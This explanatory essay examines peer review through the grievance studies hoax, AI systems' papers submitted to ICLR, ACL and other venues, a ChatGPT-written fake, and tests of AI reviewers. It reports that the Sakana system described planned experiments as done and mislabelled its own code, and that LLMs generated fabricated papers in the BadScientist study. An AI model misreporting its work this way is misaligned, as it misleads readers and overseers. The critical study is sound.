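The four accepted papers that contained no data are a better test of the authors' theory, because reviewers could have seen everything wrong with them. They were the *Affilia* and *Hypatia* papers, one about bodybuilding for fat people, and "Moon Meetings". Lindsay wrote "Moon Meetings", a rambling monologue by a divorced feminist, in under six hours, and took much of the text from an automatic generator of teenage poetry. The *Journal of Poetry Therapy* accepted it without asking for changes. This looks like the project's clearest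 failure of review, and it seems to conflict with the authors' finding that obvious hoaxes did not work. However, it is weak evidence about gender studies, because it involves only one journal, and that journal covers poetry therapy.

### What the reviewers taught the authors

In *"The Grievance Studies Affair" Project* (2020), the Finnish sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz reconstructed the project as an experiment and compared it with earlier hoaxes and systematic studies of peer review. He found that journals with higher impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited) were more likely to reject the fakes, and that papers with supposed data did better. The hoaxers improved with reviewers' advice and learned fairly quickly how to write an acceptable article. In the process, the line between a hoax and a serious paper "gradually became blurred". Lagerspetz concluded that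 the project had failed to provide the evidence the hoaxers sought.

The authors' own figures fit this account of learning. At first, none of their papers reached reviewers, and after a few months about 94% did. They would not see this as a criticism, because they wanted to become fluent in the field. They thought the important result was what the reviewers taught them, and they considered the reviews more revealing than the acceptances.

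The reviews contain both good advice and political advice, sometimes from the same person. The authors sent *Porn Studies* a paper in which four men watched pornography for a year and took psychological tests. A reviewer told them to remove the statistics, because averaging four people reveals little, and warned them against "mansplaining". At *Fat Studies*, a reviewer objected to the phrase "final frontier" because it suggested colonial conquest. A reviewer for another journal suggested the term "transhysteria", which the authors adopted. The worst reviewing may have been of an incoherent paper on feminist AI. Two experts approved it, and their only recorded comments were about its length and format.

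These examples are evidence that some reviewers judged papers partly by their politics. They do not show how common this was, because the authors' essay prints only comments chosen to make their case, although they also posted the full reviews. Encouragement from a reviewer can also be misleading. One paper argued that a man who masturbates while thinking of a woman without her permission has committed a form of violence against her. The authors quoted a reviewer's long, friendly suggestions for developing this idea, but *Sociological Theory* had rejected the paper. One of its reviewers, David Schieber, complained that they had turned an attempt to help people with a rejected paper into an indictment of his field. He had a point, since reviewers often try to be kind when they turn down a paper.

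The authors had a better answer than earlier hoaxers to the complaint that they picked easy targets. *Hypatia* and *Gender, Place and Culture* are leading journals in their specialties, and both used referees, unlike *Social Text* at the time of Sokal's hoax. Lagerspetz's finding about impact factors weakens this answer a little, but it doesn't show that the higher-ranked journals were better at spotting fakes, because such journals tend to reject more submissions of every kind.

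Lagerspetz also thought the project's ending showed that the scientific community uncovers fraud in the long run, but this seems too optimistic. A Twitter account and several journalists did much of the investigating, and only because the dog park paper was so strange. Nobody had exposed the other three published papers.

The speed of the project is also weak evidence against the fields. The authors noted that seven papers in seven years is often said to be enough for tenure, and that they had seven acceptances after ten months of writing. But Cole learned from Pluckrose that the three of them had spent about 155 hours a week on the project between them, and they had skipped the slowest part of empirical research by making up their data. The fieldwork would have taken a year for the dog park paper and two years for a paper about the restaurant chain Hooters. Cole calculates that they were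 doing as much writing as 84 average academics. This is hard to take literally, because it assumes that an academic spends under two hours a week on manuscripts, but the comparison with tenure was certainly unfair.

### Should one of the papers be put back?

After the authors revealed the hoax, *Fat Studies* retracted "Who Are They to Judge?", which proposed adding non-competitive displays of fat bodies to bodybuilding. They had published it under the name of Richard Baldwin, a real professor, with his permission. In *Why the “Hoax” Paper of Baldwin (2018) Should Be Reinstated*, Cole (2020) argues that the retraction was a mistake. Cole read the paper as an outsider to the field and came to agree with many of its arguments.

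Cole argues that the quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether its authors believe it. Scientists often suggest explanations that they don't believe, and others can test them anyway. Cole also imagines a psychologist who published evidence that people can see into the future and now announces that it was a hoax to expose bad statistics. The announcement would not change the evidence. In the same way, if the bodybuilding paper differs from the rest of its field only in its authors' intentions, it belongs to that field.

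Lindsay, Pluckrose and Boghossian (2021), in *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated*, agreed that the journal should restore the paper, and even that people should not think of the project as a set of hoaxes. Cole was unimpressed by the change of label, since the three had written a magazine article in 2018 explaining "why we hoaxed journals". Their agreement still makes sense, because if the paper is a normal example of fat studies, they can say that its faults are normal in the field too.

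This argument works only if the paper is ludicrous as well as typical, and Cole objects that the authors never checked whether others found it ludicrous. When he and a colleague gave 400 adults a one-sentence summary of the idea, only 9.8% called it ludicrous, and most agreed with it. The survey is a useful warning against trusting one's own sense of the absurd, but it tested the idea, not the article. A paper about a popular idea can still be terrible, and this one also claimed that fat bodybuilding was already a sport. A better test would have asked scholars from other fields to rate the fake alongside genuine articles from *Fat Studies*, without knowing which was which. Low marks for all of them would have supported the authors' argument, but if only the fake had scored low, that would have counted against its reviewers and not the field.

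The authors also compared themselves to investigators who carry fake passports through border control to see whether the guards notice. Cole replied that reviewers, unlike border guards, do not expect forgeries. That is a good defense of reviewers who missed the invented data, but not of reviewers who missed the bad arguments.

Cole's case for reinstatement has a similar limit. A journal could reasonably retract the bodybuilding paper for its false authorship alone, but readers can still assess its argument on the merits. They can't do that with the dog park paper, because its argument relies on observations that nobody made.

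## What happened when AI systems' papers were sent to human reviewers?

The grievance studies hoaxers wrote papers they thought were bad and tried to get them accepted. In early 2025 three companies, Sakana AI, Autoscience and Intology, sent reviewers papers written by AI systems that they hoped were good. Honest submissions like these test whether AI research can meet a venue's standard. All three companies soon announced successes, though the venues differed greatly in strictness and the systems had different amounts of human help. Later that year, a professor in Spain had a chatbot write a deliberate fake, which tested whether anyone would notice the fabrication.

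### From a workshop's theme to a finished paper

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist with researchers at the University of British Columbia and Oxford. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe its second version, in which a program coordinates several LLMs. They used it to write papers for "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at the ICLR conference in April 2025. The workshop was for negative results, meaning ideas in deep learning that had not worked as hoped.

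Given the theme, the system proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a list of experiments, and searches a database of papers to check that they are new. It then runs the experiments, all on a computer. An LLM writes a plan and code, which the system executes. If the code crashes, the system records the error. If it runs, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images checks them for missing labels and misleading graphics. The system counts both crashes and bad plots as failures.

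The system makes many such attempts in parallel. Each new attempt either repairs one that failed or improves one that worked, and an LLM chooses which to develop further. The work has four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, in which the system alters or removes parts of the method to see which matter. An LLM then writes the paper and revises it to fit the page limit. The process takes up to 15 hours. Jeff Clune, who helped lead the project, put the cost at about $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

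In the last step, the model that writes the paper is given the plans and code as well as the results, and it can report planned work as done. One of the three submitted papers was about label noise (wrong labels in the training data). It discussed a correction called temperature scaling as part of the study, but the system had only written the code for it and never used it. Another paper, on recognizing crop pests in photographs, used the term "multi-dataset training" for simpler code that trained a separate model on each dataset, which the system had fallen back on after failing to train one model on several datasets at once.

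### How people chose the three papers

The system generated about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme, and about 20 more when the team asked for practical subjects such as agriculture and public health. The team picked three. For each idea, they ran the whole process several times from different random starting points and submitted the best manuscript. Nobody edited the text, the code or the results. For the pest paper, though, people had to download the photographs because the system couldn't, and they cut the collection to a tenth of its size to save time.

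Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that would pass review, and selecting papers is a reasonable way to answer that question. But because the papers were selected, the result doesn't show how often the system's ordinary output would succeed.

A later paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), plays down the selection. It points out that without filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. But if the team had submitted all of them, reviewers would have had to do the filtering.

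### The terms of the experiment

ICLR's leaders and the workshop's organisers gave permission in advance, and the University of British Columbia's IRB approved the study. The team and the organisers agreed to limit the test to three papers to avoid overburdening reviewers, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). The workshop received 43 submissions, including those three. Reviewers knew beforehand that a few submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers. They learned the details afterwards. The team promised to withdraw its papers after review, whatever the outcome, because researchers had not yet agreed whether to publish AI-generated papers alongside papers by people.

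These terms could have affected the scores in either direction. Reviewers who disliked the idea of AI-written papers could opt out, leaving a friendlier group, but those who stayed had been warned and so had reason to be suspicious. The warning may not have mattered much, since in Godlee's experiment at the *BMJ*, reviewers who knew they were in a study found about as many errors as those who did not. The 40 other submissions went through the same review at the same time, so they provide a rough control, which the Sokal and grievance studies hoaxes lacked.

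### One good score out of three

Yamada and colleagues published the reviews for which they had permission, along with their own assessments:

| Subject of the paper | Scores from workshop reviewers | Team's own verdict for a workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching networks to combine familiar parts in new ways | 6, 7, 6 | Borderline accept |
| Recognizing crop pests | 3, 7, 4 | Reject |
| Label noise | 3, 3 | Reject |

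The successful paper tested a way to make a neural network better at handling new combinations of elements it had already learned, in this case arithmetic expressions. The method penalized abrupt changes in the network's internal representation from one step to the next. It did not help, but the workshop was for negative results. The paper's average score of 6.33 ranked it roughly 19th out of 43 submissions, in the top 45% and well within the roughly 70% that the workshop accepted.

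The other two papers deserved their low scores. Both had question marks where references should have been, and one reviewer of the label noise paper thought it was still a draft. The reviews of the pest paper show how much a score depends on who reads the paper, as the NeurIPS experiments had also found. One reviewer thought the pest paper deserved a clear rejection, while another noticed the missing references but gave it a 7. Still, the workshop's overall judgement of all three papers matched the team's.

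With one success in three attempts, the 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The venue was also lenient. If three typical submissions each have a 70% chance of acceptance, there is about a 97% chance that at least one gets in. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could have done as well.

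The paper passed the reviewers, but the workshop's organisers never made a final decision on it. Normally they would have done so after reading the reviews, but they did not because they knew that the team would withdraw the paper. Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers could in theory have rejected it. Lu and colleagues report that the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, which is probably right, given the scores. Many retellings nevertheless say that the workshop accepted it.

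### What the reviewers missed

The team then checked the code behind the successful paper and found that about 57% of the examples overlapped between the training and test sets. Researchers normally test a network on examples it did not see in training, because otherwise it can do well by memorizing the answers. The finding that the penalty didn't help may still hold, since the network had the same advantage with and without it. But the paper was about handling new combinations, so the overlap undermines its main measurement. Yamada and colleagues seem generous in still calling the paper technically sound.

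A reviewer could hardly have discovered the overlap without examining the code or data. A false statement in the pest paper would have been just as hard to detect. The paper described a collection of 25,126 photographs, but the system had used about 2,500. People had reduced the collection, which the paper did not mention.

Other errors were visible in the successful paper itself. The text contradicted one graph, which showed one type of network clearly outperforming another, and a caption misdescribed a second graph. The paper also cited a 2016 textbook as the source of a famous 1997 network design. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions these errors. One of those reviewers seems to have misunderstood which part of the network the penalty applied to, and the team thought the paper's wording made that mistake easy. The other recommended acceptance but chose a confidence rating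 that means the reviewer quite likely "did not understand central parts of the paper".

These lapses resemble those in the planted-error experiments, although here nobody had planted the errors. They show that a score of 6.33 didn't guarantee reliable results. The reviewers weren't necessarily wrong to recommend the paper, because workshops exist partly to discuss preliminary work. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that Nihar Shah's team later found hidden flaws in experiments by the same system.

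### The *Nature* paper

In March 2026 *Nature* published Lu and colleagues' account of the whole AI Scientist project, which is separate from the four-page paper that the AI Scientist wrote. Their account is more careful than some of the earlier publicity. In the abstract, they write that the AI Scientist's manuscript "passed the first round of peer review" for a workshop, and they give the workshop's acceptance rate in the next sentence. The ICLR main conference accepted 32% of submissions in the same year as the workshop, and the team judged that none of the three papers would have met its standard.

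Lu and colleagues also found that the system wrote better papers when they gave it newer LLMs, although they judged the papers with an automated reviewer they had built. *Nature* disclosed that several of them worked for Sakana AI or advised it.

Maria Liakata, an outside researcher who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, said the approach had no real novelty. Clune called the system's papers "okay but not great" and said their ideas, logic and writing did not fit together well. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University and one of *Nature*'s reviewers for the paper, told Undark that such systems made him a little uneasy because generating hypotheses and reading the literature was his own job.

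The workshop result is now mostly out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In 2025 the system wrote its code with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got feedback from GPT-4o, and developers have since replaced both models many times. A poor score for that system is no reason to expect a poor score from one built on current models.

### Autoscience's rival claim

On March 3, 2025, the American startup Autoscience announced that reviewers had accepted papers by its AI system, Carl, for ICLR's Tiny Papers track. Carl had written them with "minimal human involvement", according to AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025). Tiny Papers were short submissions that some ICLR workshops took alongside their ordinary ones. Three of Carl's four papers were accepted. Unlike Sakana's reviewers, Carl's did not know that one of the authors was an AI system.

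Sakana AI and Autoscience then argued about which had been first. Sakana AI pointed out that people had written the "related works" section of Carl's papers, polished the language, and corrected the citations and formatting. It added that the track aimed to be inclusive and that reviewers had, on average, recommended rejecting the papers. Autoscience replied that it had a higher success rate, that its papers had gone through the organisers' final decision, and that it had not relied on a niche workshop for negative results. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*, reports this reply and adds that an ICLR workshop later accepted a full-length paper by Carl. Autoscience said people had edited only the citations and formatting of that paper.

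Sakana had good reviews but no final decision, while Autoscience had favorable final decisions despite, if Sakana was right, mostly unfavorable reviews. Their success rates, three in four for Autoscience and one in three for Sakana, don't show which system was better. If the systems were equally good and the venues equally strict, chance alone would give Autoscience a lead at least that large about 37% of the time.

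### A main conference accepts Zochi's paper

Intology chose a much harder venue, the main program of the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The company announced in *Zochi Publishes a Paper* that the conference had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi.

ACL, the leading conference on language processing, accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for its main program that year, or about 20%, according to ACL (2025). Zochi's paper, about weaknesses in the safeguards of language models, got a 4 from the senior reviewer who summed up the reports. Intology says this score put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

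People did more for this paper than for Sakana's. They gave Zochi a general research area, and the system chose the specific question, devised a method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Intology's staff then made the figures, fixed small errors, checked all the results and code over several rounds, and answered the reviewers. Intology nevertheless described Zochi as the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a conference of this rank. An ICLR workshop had already accepted an earlier version of the paper.

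"Independently" is too strong, because answering reviewers is part of getting a paper accepted at ACL, and checking the code is how Sakana's team found the overlap in its own paper. But the acceptance is better evidence about the quality of AI research than a workshop score, because the venue was much stricter and, by Intology's account, the central idea came from the system. It shows that an AI system with careful human checking could meet the standard of a leading conference in 2025. Intology submitted only one paper, so how often the system could do this is unknown.

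| | Sakana AI | Autoscience | Intology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | ICLR workshop on negative results | Tiny Papers track at ICLR, later a full workshop paper | ACL main conference |
| Result | One of three papers scored above the threshold | Three of four short papers accepted, then one longer one | One paper submitted and accepted |
| Human work | Choosing ideas and drafts, fetching one dataset | Related work, language, citations and formatting in the short papers | Research area, figures, corrections, checking, replies to reviewers |
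| Reviewers warned | Yes | No | No warning mentioned in the announcement |
| Final decision by the venue | No | Yes | Yes |

Intology kept its researchers as the paper's authors and recommends naming AI systems in the acknowledgements. Having human authors makes someone answerable for the work, but an acknowledgement in the published version comes too late for reviewers to choose whether to take part in a test.

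### Who pays for the reviewing?

A company can gain a good deal from the approval of unpaid reviewers. Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's founder, told Buntz that peer review "builds credibility" for automated researchers as it does for human ones, and that the papers also contribute to the scientific community. Less than a year later, Autoscience raised $14 million from investors (Buntz, 2026, *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*). The acceptances may have helped, though they may not have been what persuaded the investors.

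The companies can be criticized for using volunteers to test their products. Sakana tried to address this by asking permission, submitting only three papers and letting reviewers opt out. Intology said it submitted a single paper, which it considered valuable enough to publish, to avoid overwhelming the review process. Cowan's argument that the papers contribute to science is reasonable if they are good, but it would be more convincing if Autoscience had read everything it produced. He said of the company's internal work that "sometimes we produce more papers than we can even read ourselves".

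The total can be large even if each company submits only a few papers. Sakana's three papers were 7% of the submissions to the workshop. If ten other groups had each sent three, AI systems would have written 33 of 73 submissions, or 45%. Checking the papers properly takes even longer than reviewing them. *The AI Scientist-v2*, which the team presented at the same workshop, describes verifying the system's output as "time-intensive" in its abstract. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expected AI-written papers to make the strain on reviewers much worse.

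ICLR had tightened its rules by then. For 2026, it required authors to disclose any LLM use and held them responsible for what the LLM wrote, as it explained after complaints about machine-generated papers and reviews. It advised its workshops to adopt the same policy. Sui told Scientific American that the main conference did not allow purely AI-written papers, but acknowledged that venues usually can't reliably detect them. The rule therefore mostly stops people who are open about submitting such papers. A team that wanted to repeat Sakana's experiment at the main conference would have to ask for an exemption, though its papers might well get through if it kept quiet.

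Sakana AI watermarks its system's papers as AI-generated and recommends that others do the same. Watermarks would help reviewers recognise AI-generated papers from developers who cooperate. Aaron Schein, an organiser of the workshop Sakana submitted to, doubted that anyone could stop people from generating papers with AI.

### A fake written with a chatbot

The AI companies did not know in advance whether their papers were sound, so Sakana's team had to check the code. Someone who submits a deliberate fake knows from the start that it should be rejected, so a journal that accepts it has made a mistake, however well the chatbot wrote it.

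Pascual Diago, who studies mathematics education at the University of Valencia, describes in Retraction Watch's *Forget pickles and ice cream* how he submitted a fake paper to the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*. He was tired of emails from dubious publishers, and in October 2025 he answered an invitation from the journal. ChatGPT wrote the abstract, which claimed that putting the Fibonacci sequence into labor charts gave pregnant mathematicians "mild cravings for prime numbers". When the journal asked for the full article, ChatGPT wrote that too. Diago submitted it on November 3 under the name Pascual Chiago, with meaningless graphs and references to authors called Sneakydez and Cheatillo.

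Nine days later the journal demanded a reply within 24 hours to reviewers' comments that Diago had not yet received. In the comments, which arrived later, the reviewers called the paper "fairly written and interesting" and asked for citations to unrelated articles in chemistry journals. Diago highlighted random passages in yellow, changed none of them, added the citations along with some invented ones, and sent the file back after five minutes. The journal accepted it within an hour and asked for $2,949. Diago did not pay, but the journal published the paper and was still asking for the money in March 2026.

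It is hard to believe that anyone assessed the article. A reader of Diago's account noticed that all four articles the "reviewer" wanted cited shared an author, which suggests that the review was meant to collect citations. Another reader found that the journal had printed the fake's title at the top of every page of a different article in the same issue. OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, indexed the fake and counted two of the requested citations, so the hoax added to the citation counts of real authors who may have had nothing to do with it.

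The result adds little to what Bohannon's fake cancer papers had already shown about journals that charge a fee. The publisher had been on Beall's blacklist for years, and Diago doubted that AI was needed to make the point. SCIgen would probably have worked just as well. ChatGPT's main advantage over SCIgen is that it can write fakes that sound sensible, but the hoax didn't use that ability because Diago asked for a nonsensical paper.

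A harder test would be to send a plausible paper about an invented medical technique to a journal with real reviewers. The reviewers would have to trust the measurements, as they do with an honest paper, but a specialist could still ask whether the technique was physically possible.

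## Do AI reviewers catch what people miss?

An editor can spend weeks looking for a specialist to review a paper, while an AI review takes minutes. For its 2026 conference, AAAI had an LLM-based system review all 22,977 papers that reached full review. The system finished in under a day for less than $1 a paper, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). The AI reviews supplemented the human ones and gave no scores. If such reviews reliably caught errors, the growth in submissions would be a much smaller problem. Researchers have tested whether they do by planting errors, as the *BMJ* did with its own reviewers.

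### Finding planted errors

In late 2025, AI reviewers did fairly poorly. Xi and colleagues compiled 713 altered papers, each with an error that undermined one of its main claims, and let each model point to ten suspect passages. The best model, GPT-5, found the error 39.1% of the time. By June 2026, newer models were getting better results. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, and the best combination of model and reviewing software caught 71.6% of them.

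Litvak got almost the same result in psychology, where the best of 11 systems found 71 of 100 errors. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30, and all 11 together found 93. The match between 71 and 71.6 means little, because investigators decide how hard their errors are to find. Litvak made his errors subtler after the models caught nearly all of his first set. He only spot-checked the final set, and he used an LLM to judge which errors each system had found.

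The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration (a study plan filed in advance). Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. A reviewer can notice an omission only by knowing what should be there, whereas a wrong number often conflicts with something else in the paper.

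### How many of the objections are false?

The systems that found more errors also tended to make more comments, and Litvak did not measure how many of those comments were false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and the worst made 125. Another made 704, or about 70 per paper, but caught only 66 errors. Someone would have to check which comments were right.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measured false alarms on copies of papers without planted errors. The investigators planted 357 errors in other copies of the papers, which were 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors affected mathematics, numbers, descriptions of cited work, and general consistency, and each was graded as subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquoted a value, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion.

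The table gives results for some of the systems. "False" is the share of a system's objections to unaltered papers that were clearly wrong, according to other LLMs and some automatic checks. Skepthical is the investigators' own system, and Claude Code is an AI agent that can run programs.

| Reviewer and instructions | Astrophysics: errors found | Astrophysics: false | Machine learning: errors found | Machine learning: false |
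|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short list of checks | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

The choice of model and the instructions both greatly affected the results. A short list of things to check helped GPT-5.5 find more errors in both fields, but it also roughly doubled the share of its objections that were false, which a count of errors found would not show. Objections about mathematics were the least reliable. Those raised by the stronger systems were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning.

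The low percentages in the "false" columns are not false rejection rates. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. Many of the others may have been correct, since preprints often contain errors, but the investigators also did not count ambiguous objections as false. Rejecting every paper that drew an objection might have meant rejecting all 15. A person checked the LLM panel's judgments for only one paper, and only on whether systems had found the planted errors. The person and the panel agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel credited a system with finding an error when the person did not.

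In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four LLMs reviewed 200 articles already published in leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and 75.6% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. Some of the articles may have deserved those verdicts, but the figure ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another, and a verdict that is the same for every paper is useless to an editor. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

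### Why finding an error differs from judging a paper

Most planted errors are local. A reviewer can find them by comparing two passages, redoing a calculation or looking up a source, and there is a right answer. But to decide whether a paper is worth publishing, a reviewer has to weigh its faults against its merits and compare it with what the field already knows. An important paper may have a wrong number in its abstract, and a paper may be trivial even if it has no errors. In a survey after the AAAI trial, Biswas and colleagues found that people rated AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors but thought them more likely to overemphasize minor issues.

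*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older models on 165 ICLR submissions. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear acceptances. The models, reading only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. They found 12.1% of 145 planted errors, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. Letting them see the figures raised their scores and made them miss more errors.

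Alharbi also showed the models the same papers with no authors named, with authors at famous institutions, and with authors at invented obscure ones. Peters and Ceci lacked this kind of control when they resubmitted published psychology articles. Prestige made no difference, and one model's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38. This is mildly encouraging, but when a model gives almost every paper a 7, its scores have little room to vary with prestige.

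High scores are more worrying when the paper is fraudulent. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an LLM wrote papers about experiments nobody had run, and three other LLMs reviewed them. The investigators set an acceptance threshold meant to match ICLR's acceptance rate for real submissions, about 32%. At that threshold, the reviewers accepted 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the batch. At a slightly lower threshold, the highest figure was 82%.

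Human reviewers can't tell when data is invented either, so some of these acceptances are excusable. Recommending a paper after raising a concern about its integrity is harder to excuse. The model that raised the most concerns, o3, still gave passing scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it raised them about. When asked only to look for fabrication, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones. If 5% of submissions were fabricated, only about 6% of the papers it flagged would be fabricated.

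Newer models have replaced all three of those reviewers, and there is evidence that AI scores have improved. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared LLMs with human reviewers on 1,404 conference submissions and found that an individual LLM's scores agreed with human scores about as well as human scores agreed with each other. So the flat scores in Alharbi's test are probably not typical of current models. But matching human reviewers is a modest standard, given how often two NeurIPS committees disagreed about the same paper.

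### Do similar models miss the same things?

LLMs learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them in similar ways, so they might overlook the same errors. Litvak's results fit this. His 11 systems together missed seven errors in 100, but would have missed only about one in 6,500 if they had found errors independently of one another at the rates he measured. This doesn't show that LLMs have blind spots that people lack, because some errors are hard for everyone to find, as the *BMJ* experiments suggested.

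Comparing LLMs and people on the same papers is more informative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI systems' reviews of 82 manuscripts with the reviews people had written for *Nature* and its sister journals. When two criticisms of the same manuscript came from different AI reviewers, they made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% when they came from different people. Review length explains some of this difference, because the AI reviewers could make at most five points while people averaged nearly nine, and two short lists of main points are likely to be more alike.

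Mueller found the same problem with scores. The LLMs' errors in judging papers were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. A panel of eight LLMs scored papers only as well as two or three people, and missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised, though some of those weaknesses may not have been real. Mueller tried six remedies, including a more varied mix of models, but none both made the LLM reviewers independent and improved the panel's scores.

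Combining models works better for local errors. Nguyen and colleagues raised the share caught from 71.6% to 83.3% by pooling six models. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the citation and numerical errors found by Skepthical and Claude Code overlapped hardly more than they would by chance. This is probably because Skepthical had to read the cited papers, while Claude Code wrote programs to check the numbers and never opened a cited paper, though it could have. By contrast, Litvak ran the same models three times and found no additional errors. An editor who wants a second AI opinion would therefore probably do better with a reviewer that checks different things.

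The reviews that people submit are also becoming more alike. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how much the criticisms in two reviews of the same ICLR paper overlapped, and found that the overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Undisclosed AI-written reviews probably caused part of the rise, but overlap also rose from 10.8% to 14.5% among reviews that an AI-text detector did not flag.

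Authors can use the same models as reviewers, which may make AI review less useful over time. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger says many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. He reports counterexamples serious enough to require reworking a central claim in 5.95% of 656 mathematics preprints from before August 2026, but in only 1.46% of 137 from August and September. The second figure represents just two papers, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if authors fix everything a model finds, a reviewer using the same model will mostly be left with errors the model can't detect.

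### Which comparisons with people are fair?

Comparing Litvak's 71% with the much lower figures for reviewers at the *BMJ* and in Shah's experiment doesn't show whether AI systems or people would do better on the same paper. The papers and errors were different, and people may stop writing once they have found a fatal flaw, while an AI system will go on to list dozens of smaller problems.

The study by Kim and colleagues makes a much fairer comparison, because people and AI systems reviewed the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They judged 92.3% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 79.1% from the worst and 82% to 86% from the three AI systems. However, the AI systems' correct criticisms were more often significant. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well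 supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's.

The limit of five points probably helped the AI systems, because a reviewer who gives only its five best points should get a higher average than one who also lists minor complaints, as people did. Kim and colleagues, however, consider the limit a stricter test. The ratings also leave out what each reviewer missed, so someone who made one excellent criticism and overlooked nine serious errors would score 100%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something no human reviewer had mentioned, and four-fifths of those were correct. Kim and colleagues concluded that AI reviewers should complement people, not replace them.

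King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct than reviews by well-paid experts, even though editors and authors had considered those expert reviews unusually good. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that the judges in the blind comparisons were an AI model and former journal editors. Editors' preferences are worth knowing, but a thorough, constructive review can still miss the most important error.

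Other comparisons of human and AI reviews of the same manuscripts have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite two. In a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In the AAAI survey, 46.6% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Respondents volunteered, so their views may not be typical.

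None of these studies had people and current AI systems review the same papers under the same instructions, with errors planted in only some copies. A direct answer would require that comparison.

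## What do venues find when they check authors and reviewers?

Outsiders ran most of the tests so far to find out how well journals and conferences judge papers. By 2026 journals and conferences were running their own tests on both authors and reviewers. They suspected that some authors did not understand the papers they had submitted, and that some reviewers were pasting in a chatbot's opinion instead of giving their own. Their methods ranged from a conversation to instructions hidden in a PDF, and some are far more likely than others to lead to false accusations.

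### Ten papers due for rejection

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a volunteer-run journal, desk-rejected about 6% of submissions in 2023 and about 53% by the summer of 2026. Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief and a researcher on peer review, wanted to check whether these rejections were sound. Over two weeks in August, Shah informally picked ten papers that were due for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. The invitation said that an editor hoped to understand the paper better before it went out for review, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Shah's post about the trial.

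One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy to talk, and one made an appointment but didn't appear. For the other seven papers, Shah met the authors, who ranged from undergraduates to a university teacher. Some questions were basic, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. Others were about technical details and experimental design.

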